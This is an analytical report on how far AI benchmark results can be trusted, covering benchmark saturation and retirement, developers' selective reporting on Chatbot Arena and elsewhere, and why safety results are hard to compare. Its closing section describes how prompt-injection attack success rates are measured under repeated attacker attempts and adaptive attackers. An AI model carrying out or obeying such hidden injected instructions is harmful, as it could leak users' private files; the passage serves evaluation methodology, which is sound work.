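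saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

If the top five models' scores are close together relative to their uncertainty, R is small and saturation is close to 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (at least 0.7).

That count is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers used the square root of the number of questions when they calculated the standard error. This kept a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, but it treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100. Suppose the best model scores 91% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 89%. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points with 100 questions, which gives a high saturation of 0.80, but 0.42 points with all 10,000, which gives a saturation of practically zero. When the researchers reran their analysis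 with the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band (out of five). The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

The formula also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the top models are bunched near the ceiling, from stagnation, where they are bunched lower down and a better model could still score higher. Their index is high in both cases, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated.

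Benchmark age and the number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this difference was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private had no detectable effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

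Developers may adopt a benchmark because models have room to improve on it, but these studies give little sign that they drop it promptly once that room is gone. They may have good reasons to keep it, since an old benchmark allows comparison with older models and a sudden fall in scores can reveal that something has broken. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping saturated benchmarks as basic checks for such failures. The correlations can't show how quickly developers drop saturated benchmarks, because both studies count reports over a long period. A benchmark that every developer used in early 2025 and dropped a year later would look much like one still in use.

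### How MMLU faded

MMLU, a 2020 benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, was still in Anthropic's main results table for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) gave scores above 90% on MMLU as a reason for building a harder test. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, was one of the paper's senior authors.

MMLU then faded from reports on leading models much faster than from others. Baack and colleagues found that it already ranked far lower in 2025 launch posts for closed models than in those for open-weight ones. By August 2026, it had disappeared from reports on the leading models. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no MMLU score for any of four leading models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max), but they did find one for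 India's Sarvam-105B, which scored 90.6%.

Developers may stop reporting a benchmark because it is saturated, with top models all scoring near the maximum, or because its questions contain errors. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. With that many errors, a difference of a few points between models scoring above 90% means very little. Developers could also switch from MMLU to the harder MMLU-Pro, which Zhu and colleagues found in use for 47 of the 117 models they studied.

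But saturation and errors can't be the whole explanation, because developers still use the same questions in translation. MMMLU consists of MMLU's test questions in other languages. It has about as little headroom as the original and presumably inherited many of its errors. Yet Baack and colleagues ranked it eighth for closed models in 2025, and it is still used mainly for stronger models. Developers may keep it because there are fewer well-known tests of a model's multilingual ability than of its general knowledge.

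Developers stopped including MMLU in their reports at different times, apparently without any announcement, and readers had to work out why.

### How OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, about 18 months after introducing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. In it, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too.

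The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were at fault. It selected 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one case, they required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

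The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks, where faults were most likely. But even if every other task was sound, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the total, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%, so the best reported score was already close to the highest a model could fairly reach.

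Some models had probably also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID.

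This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how much their scores benefited. GPT-5 had the correct solution when it questioned the models, so it could have given away hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. The announcement also gives only examples, not a count of the tasks each model remembered.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, though it acknowledged finding some contamination there too. It had begun reporting SWE-bench Pro results months before it explained the change. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but keeps a page of results for it.

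An announced retirement is more useful than a silent one because outsiders can check the reasons. They can examine the faulty tasks, question the choice of 138, or decide that the benchmark is still good enough for weaker models. But announcing a retirement casts doubt on scores the developer has already advertised, so it's probably easier when progress on the benchmark has slowed, as it had here, and there are fewer new gains to advertise.

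### Do developers weed out bad benchmarks?

Humanity's Last Exam suggests that developers do not always stop using a benchmark once its faults are public. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly conflicted with the official answers to 29% (±3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

The exam's organisers probably made such errors more likely by screening out questions that leading models could already answer. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the screen. Expert reviewers were meant to catch these cases, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

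The exam's creators had already tried to correct its errors. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, a public programme for reporting errors ended on March 21, 2025, and the final set of 2,500 questions was dated April 3. FutureHouse published its review three months later, so it apparently found errors that the creators had missed. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

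In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues responded with a lower estimate of expert disagreement, 18% for a health-focused subset of the questions. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count against an answer, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach. Part of the gap therefore comes from how disagreement is defined.

Developers kept using the exam after the criticism. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of its mentions in 2025 launch posts came after FutureHouse's review, but this figure doesn't fully support their conclusion that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. The exam appeared in late January, so roughly half of its first year came after the review, and a benchmark that was still spreading would have more mentions in the second half anyway. The exam might have spread faster without the review, but there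 is no comparison to test this.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, contamination and unstable scoring. They took a benchmark from developers' documents only if it appeared in at least five of them, so many of these problems were in tests in regular use. The count includes minor problems as well as serious ones, and older benchmarks have had more time to attract scrutiny. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers quickly discard flawed tests.

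Errors in a benchmark's answers may matter more as scores rise. Biology and medicine make up about 11% of Humanity's Last Exam and chemistry about 7%. If FutureHouse's 29% rate of disputed answers held for all of those questions, about 5% of the whole exam would have a disputed answer (0.29 × 0.18). That matters little when the best models score 40%, but a lot when they score 90%.

| Benchmark | Known share of faulty items | High score | Outcome |
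|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | Above 90% | Faded from reports on leading models |
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 16.4% | 80.9% | OpenAI retired it publicly |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 5%, from biology and chemistry alone | 64.7%, with tools | Still in use in August 2026 |

These three cases fit the explanation but are too few to establish it. GPQA Diamond also counts against any simple rule, because OpenAI's September 2026 launch post still included it even though it was saturated by then.

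### Proposals for retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues argue that the field needs a formal way to retire benchmarks because developers have little incentive to give up tests on which their models look good. A new test also interrupts comparisons and can undermine earlier claims. They list seven grounds for retirement:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced data that a model can exploit
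- a high rate of wrong labels or answers
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes over time in what words or labels mean

They deliberately set no numerical thresholds and compare the list to case law, which develops through precedent. This makes the list flexible, but two reviewers could apply it to MMLU and reach opposite conclusions.

In one proposed process for retiring a benchmark, its creators would normally assess it, publish a report, and notify its users. A government agency or industry group could step in if the creators had abandoned the benchmark or refused to act, and the creators could appeal. Reviewers could also retire only part of a benchmark, removing faulty questions and keeping the rest under a new version number.

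The researchers wrote a sample report for the original SWE-bench to show what such a report would contain. It lists the benchmark's real faults but uses invented dates, and it recommends SWE-bench Verified as the replacement. Less than a year after the researchers published the sample, OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified as well. Retiring a benchmark therefore can't be a single decision, and the recommended replacement needs regular review too.

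OpenAI's announcement contains much of what the sample report calls for, including the reasons, the evidence and an alternative. It gives less guidance on how readers should treat older scores. The sample report, by contrast, states that results on the original SWE-bench are no longer valid for comparison.

Their most forceful recommendation is to discourage the use of retired benchmarks through compliance rules, and even to block access to models tested on them. This could easily backfire. An old benchmark can still reveal a fault or allow a comparison with an older model, and a developer that feared a penalty could run the test and not report the result. Requiring developers to label retired benchmarks clearly would avoid most of this problem.

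Akhtar and colleagues recommend that researchers design benchmarks with larger test sets, regular new questions, and criteria for revision or retirement set in advance. They also want leaderboards to show the uncertainty in each score, so that readers could see when a benchmark had stopped distinguishing between the top models, even if nobody had formally retired it.

### Why a missing score doesn't explain itself

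When a developer leaves out a benchmark, the omission alone doesn't show why. Agarwal and Jain list four possibilities: the developer never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or considered it irrelevant to the model. They don't try to choose between these because the public record doesn't contain enough information to do so.

Benchmark scores marked "not reported" can be missing for very different reasons. One table uses that label for both GPT-5.6 on MMLU and Sarvam-105B on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments. MMLU is probably too easy to tell anyone much about GPT-5.6. ARC-AGI-3 may be too hard for Sarvam-105B, or too expensive or inconvenient to run.

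SWE-bench Verified raises the same difficulty. Without OpenAI's announcement, a reader who noticed the missing score could have attributed it to saturation, the cost of running the test, faulty tasks or a disappointing result. OpenAI's stated reason is well supported, but the company could have had other reasons too.

Omissions are easier to judge when a developer describes them. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 because they don't run reliably on its computers, often because they need internet access or incompatible software. In one set of results, Epoch AI found that leaving out those 16 tasks changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%, but nobody can calculate the effect of an omission on a score that a developer never published.

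An outside tester can sometimes fill in a missing score by running the benchmark, which would show whether the model does badly but not whether the developer knew. Missing scores also affect the Benchmark Health Index, which calculates headroom only from published scores. If developers tend to withhold low scores, the averages are too high and the index underestimates the headroom on some benchmarks.

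## How much do developers choose results that flatter their models?

Most of the scores that developers publish are accurate, as far as outsiders have been able to check. But developers also choose which benchmarks to report, which variant of a model to test, which evaluation setup to use, and which rival models to include in the table. Each choice can make a model look better without any false numbers. A few well-documented cases show that developers sometimes make these choices to flatter their models, but outsiders can't tell how often this happens because they don't see the results that developers leave out.

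### Four choices

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch post for a family of open-weight models, contains a well-known example of a flattering benchmark. Meta advertised that one model, Llama 4 Scout, could take in 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Its main evidence was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one planted fact in a very long text. Meta also measured how well Scout predicted long stretches of code. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the researcher Nathan Lambert objected that passing the needle test is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-context model, and named two more demanding tests, RULER and NoLiMa. Harder tests were more relevant than usual because Meta had trained Scout with a context of 256,000 tokens, so the advertised length was about 39 times longer than anything in its training. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama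 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the models struggled with other long-context tasks.

The same post shows how much the choice of rivals matters. Meta wrote that its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison had a rationale, because those three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and further down the post Meta limited its claim to "non-reasoning models". But in the summary at the top, which is all that many people read, Meta left out this limit and ranked Behemoth "among the world's smartest LLMs".

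The post also has the best-known example of a flattering variant. Meta reported a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the middle model, Llama 4 Maverick, but this was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

The clearest example of a developer choosing a flattering evaluation setup is xAI's launch of Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI reported scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest of 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, both ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (Data Phoenix, 2025) explains that the Grok models had answered each question 64 times, and only their most common answer counted. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing these scores with 86.6% for o3-mini, a figure from the independent site MathArena. On a single attempt, by xAI's own figures,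 Grok 3 mini scored 82% and Grok 3 scored 77.3%, which turns the larger model's 6.7-point lead over o3-mini into a 9.3-point deficit.

Taking the most common answer helps because wrong answers tend to vary. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and never gives any one wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt earns 0.4 points on average, but the most common of 64 answers will almost always be right. This is a legitimate way to use a model, though it takes 64 times as much computation, and it is a poor comparison with a model that wasn't tested the same way.

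These choices can also affect a table unintentionally. When developers copy rivals' scores from public documents, they also copy differences in setup. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, documents its comparisons unusually carefully, giving the source of every rival's score. In one of its benchmarks, Tau2-Bench, a model deals with a simulated user. Changing only the model that plays the user moved a score by up to 23.7 points.

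Lawrence Chan's 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes two earlier examples. OpenAI announced a score of 88.7% on MMLU for GPT-4o, but it had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and compared it with models that had not been prompted that way. With the same method as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan also found that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for the original GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. Chan didn't think Anthropic had acted unreasonably, and still rated Opus slightly better in use.

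Academic researchers have the same temptations. A 2024 review looked at 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. It found that 60 of them understated how well the standard methods perform, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and only random noise determines which scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about 10. If one developer reports only the benchmarks its model won, its table will show that model winning everywhere, and the other developer can do the same with the rest. If either developer had chosen 10 benchmarks before testing, its model would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of winning all of them.

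The leads will look real too. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of σ, then the average lead on the chosen benchmarks is:

average lead = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

With noise of 2 points, the table would show an average lead of about 2.3 points between two models that don't differ at all.

Choosing among variants of one model works similarly. If a developer tests ten equally good variants once each, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level on average, assuming normally distributed noise. This gap grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.6 standard deviations for two variants to 1.9 for 20, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50.

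In practice, variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. If τ is the standard deviation of their true abilities, the expected advantage of the best of ten over the average variant is:

advantage = 1.54 × √(τ² + σ²)

Only a share of the winning variant's measured advantage, τ² / (τ² + σ²), is real, where τ² is the variance of the true differences between variants and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, half of the advantage will disappear when the variant is tested again. The other half is a real improvement, as long as the developer releases that variant.

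### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which now calls itself Arena, turns people's votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores determines how often one model should beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that Arena let some developers test many anonymous variants at once, see the scores, and publish only the best. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Including variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard,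 Meta's total was 43. They found no private variants from universities.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. The authors couldn't see the scores of other developers' private variants, so they don't know how much Meta or Google gained.

The researchers tried the method themselves to estimate the gain. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

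In a point-by-point reply, Arena said that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the gap between them was ordinary noise. Arena is right, since each score had a margin of about 21 points, which makes a gap of 17 only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But the criticism still stands, because a developer that can keep the higher of two scores benefits from noise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so those versions probably did differ somewhat in quality.

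The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Dividing each estimate by the expected advantage for its number of variants gives the spread of scores it assumes.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| Arena | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

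The first two estimates can't both describe the same simulation, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Arena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily, and 65 points does look far too large to be noise. Arena's figure assumes 3,000 votes per variant and, apparently, no real differences between variants. The Aya test gives a rough middle estimate. Its margins imply noise of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. Users would barely notice that gain, since they would prefer the model only about 53% of the time, but a smaller gap in the Aya test made a difference of four places in the ranking.

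Arena also replied that this advantage fades after release, because new votes keep arriving. If a developer chooses a variant after 1,000 votes and the variant then gets 2,000 more, about a third of the boost from luck remains. Arena is right about the long run, but much of the publicity comes in the first few days.

Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of limiting the practice to a few favoured companies. Arena denied this, citing a testing policy that had been public since March 2024 and nine unreleased models it had tested for Cohere since January 2025. But it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

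Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena rejected a claim that open-source models received only 8.8% of its data, putting the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones. Their estimates for the two groups, 29.7% and 8.9%, add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Neither side disputes that a few companies received a lot of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate OpenAI's share at 20.4% and Google's at 19.2%.

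Such data could help a developer tune its models to Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain with human voters could be quite different.

### The Llama 4 episode

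The experimental version of Maverick reached second place on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main problem with this result was that nobody could download that version. Luck was a smaller concern, because voters did prefer it and a retest would probably have confirmed its score.

Three days after the launch, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's match-ups so that people could judge for themselves. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder found that the model's answers were consistently longer than its opponents' and had more formatting and emoticons. The standard Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

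Meta said in its defence that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds, in Meta's favour, that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The launch post also used that label, so a careful reader could have noticed it, but the post did not mention that the public version might score much lower.

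The strongest evidence about intent came later from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was leaving to found a startup. He told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was openly critical of Meta by then, but his account fits what Arena found.

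### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. Arena has done neither. Its policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before testing ends. Only Arena's capacity limits how many variants a developer can test.

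Other changes make it harder for developers to post misleading scores. The leaderboard now lists only models that the public can use. A developer that wants a score shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules would have excluded the experimental Maverick.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 18, 2025 Arena has marked a score as "preliminary" if voters tested the model anonymously before release. The tag stays until "enough" new votes arrive. Arena had originally promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, and to require 2,000 new votes. The final rule therefore covers more cases but is vaguer about how many votes are needed.

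In July 2025, Arena changed how it weights votes, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. It later began showing the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, and it keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A developer can still pick whichever variant scored highest by chance, but readers can now see when a lead is too small to mean much.

### Are the published scores accurate?

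The best evidence in developers' favour comes from Epoch AI, which compared the scores developers published on GPQA Diamond with scores from its own runs. It used each developer's best-performing model among those it had tested.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
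| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference is larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. Its data rule out large exaggerations on this benchmark but not small ones, because a difference would have to exceed about two standard errors, or roughly 4 to 6 points, to be statistically significant.

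Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers published themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Judging the gaps against Epoch AI's standard errors is also somewhat lenient, because those errors are about as large as luck in the choice of questions would produce alone, and that luck affects both scores equally when both sides use the same 198 questions. Developers' scores may therefore have a small upward bias, perhaps because developers put more effort into getting the best out of their own models.

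GPQA Diamond scores would also be unwise to exaggerate, since anyone can rerun the benchmark cheaply. Results on other benchmarks may be less reassuring. In April 2025, for instance, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 scored lower on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, than OpenAI had originally stated (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The original score may still have been accurate, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on another benchmark, found that the released model was a different and smaller one.

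A second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), looked for signs of selection across many benchmarks. It put models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. It then estimated the same models' capabilities twice, once from nine recent benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported and once from ten that none had. If developers were tuning their models to the reported benchmarks or reporting only good results, models should look more capable on the first set.

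They did, but only by 0.12 units, which is about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate the study found (the researchers call it a sixth). Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37. So there is no clear sign of widespread gaming, though with 19 benchmarks the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also counts a benchmark as reported if any developer ever reported it, which makes it very hard to detect a developer that chose a different ten benchmarks to suit each new model's strengths.

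Both analyses come from Epoch AI, which has taken money from developers. Google DeepMind paid for the second one, and two of its researchers are among the authors. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, and according to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two organisations agreed to keep this secret until OpenAI announced o3. But Epoch AI also published the lower FrontierMath score for o3, which did not help OpenAI.

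Some developers publish comparisons in which competitors outperform their models. When xAI compared Grok 4.6 with other models on ten benchmarks in August 2026, competitors had the best score on seven (*The table was honest*, Onyx Digital Intelligence blog, 2026). xAI wrote that it had used the best available score for each competitor. It therefore did not report only the benchmarks it won, although it may still have left out worse results.

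A developer can report accurate scores and still mislead readers by selecting which results to report. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was within the margin of error, but its Arena score belonged to a model that people couldn't use. Similarly, Chan judged in 2024 that specific claims about benchmark scores were "almost always correct" but that headline claims were often misleading. Rerunning a published test can check the score, but not how the developer chose that test.

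### What would reveal the missing results?

The value of a table showing ten wins out of ten depends on how many benchmarks the developer ran. Suppose a model is much better than its rival and has a 90% chance of winning on any benchmark. If its developer picks ten in advance, it will win all ten about 35% of the time. Now suppose the models are equally good, and the developer runs 20 benchmarks and prints ten wins if it has them. It will have them about 59% of the time. A reader who doesn't know how many benchmarks were run can't tell these cases apart, and the perfect table may even be better evidence that the models are equal and the developer selected its wins.

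A score can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as benchmark saturation, so outsiders need to know which evaluations the developer ran, not just which scores are missing.

Preregistration would help show how much developers select flattering results. A developer would publish its list of benchmarks and its evaluation setup, with a date, before seeing the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models and then registering, on March 25, 2026, a full plan for testing models that did not yet exist, so nobody could have tuned the setup to suit them. Grok 4.20 was the first model to qualify, followed by five more.

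That safeguard is weaker for a developer testing its own model, because it can run benchmarks privately on early versions and register only those with promising results. To prevent this, it would have to register its tests before training was far along, when it might not know which ones would be useful. For chemical and biological risks, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends a more modest commitment, in which developers announce an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantial increase in risk but don't have to fix every test in advance.

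Very few people seem to preregister AI evaluations so far. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims* cites data from Evaluation Cards, a 2026 proposal for reporting AI test results, in which the preregistration field was empty for nearly all of 635 benchmarks. The PRML document is a funding pitch for a preregistration tool, so its author has an interest in showing that preregistration is rare, but the figure would be easy to check.

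A full list of the tests a developer ran would be simpler, and it would be useful even without every score. If Meta had disclosed that it tested 27 variants, readers could have discounted the best score by about two standard deviations of noise. The list should also count the setups the developer tried and the rivals it tested but left out. But outsiders would have to trust the developer to list everything, except where someone else ran the tests. Arena, for example, already has every score that developers have withdrawn from its leaderboard and could publish them itself.

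Independent reruns require the least trust in the developer. According to Scientific American, the ARC Prize Foundation ran its own tests of Grok 4 when xAI sent in its results. An outside tester can also use the same setup for every model and run benchmarks that a developer left out. But this takes money and access, and the tester's own setup can shift the scores, as the 23.7-point swing on Tau2-Bench shows. Testers can also rerun only the models that a developer makes available. They could show that the public Maverick was weaker than the version on Arena, but they can't recover the scores of variants that Meta never released.

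## Why are safety results from different developers hard to compare?

Developers of leading models mostly report the same capability benchmarks but rarely report the same safety benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tabulates published results for seven well-known models on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks (its term for tests of safety, fairness, factuality, security and similar properties). Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 responsible-AI results.

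| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. GPT-5.2's single result is on StrongREJECT, which tests whether jailbreaks can get useful answers to harmful requests, and no other model in the table has a score on it. Mistral's single result could be on the same benchmark as at most one of Claude Opus 4.5's three. So at most one of the 21 possible pairs of models shares a responsible-AI benchmark, while at least 12 pairs share a capability benchmark.

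A blank means only that Stanford HAI found no published score. Stanford HAI points out that developers run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but rarely publish results from a shared set of benchmarks. Most of the nine benchmarks date from 2024, so a developer that has moved to a newer test of the same property also gets a blank.

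Some of the blanks in the table may be mistakes. Grok 4.1 has no responsible-AI results there, but *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists WMDP, one of the nine benchmarks, among those used for it. Adding that entry would hardly change the overall pattern.

Outside testers provide only some of the comparable safety results that developers' own reports lack. Stanford HAI notes that Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and image handling. It attributes this partly to the way safety measures depend on use, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. That explanation is less convincing for jailbreaks and refusals, which matter for almost any chatbot. Developers still differ widely in whether and how they report results for both.

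### Why the same property can get very different scores

Two developers can both publish a "hallucination rate" but measure different things. The AI Index includes two third-party tests of hallucination, the tendency to make things up. In one, from the company Vectara, a model summarises news articles, and the tester counts how often it adds something false. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did this 5.3% of the time. In the other, Artificial Analysis asks 6,000 factual questions without giving the model anything to read. The closely related DeepSeek V3.2 had a hallucination rate of 82% on that test.

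One developer's system card might report an error rate of 5% and another's 82%, and both could be right because the tests differ. The 5% might come from summarising articles, where the model has the facts in front of it. The 82% might come from Artificial Analysis's test, which leaves out every question the model answered correctly and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know. A reader who compared the two figures could easily conclude that the first model was far more honest, even if the two models were the same.

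Different metrics can make results as hard to compare as different tests do. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker can keep hiding new instructions until some of them work. Suppose one developer runs each attack once and reports that 2% succeed. Another gives the attacker 100 attempts at each task and reports that the attacker succeeded on 30% of the tasks. The first model may not be safer, even though its reported rate is much lower.

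The first model's 2% attack success rate for single attempts could correspond to anywhere from 2% to 87% on the second developer's measure, which counts the tasks where an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. It would be 2% if the attack always worked on 2% of the tasks and never on the others, and 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) if every task were equally vulnerable and each attempt were independent. Similarly, the second model's 30% rate over 100 attempts could correspond to a single-attempt rate anywhere from 0.4% to 30%. The published numbers therefore don't show which model resists attacks better.

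The two developers would also have to use the same kind of attacker, because a fixed list of old attacks is easier to resist than a person or program that adapts to the model's replies. And they would need to agree on what counts as a successful attack, which could range from making the model mention the hidden instruction to making it send someone's private files.

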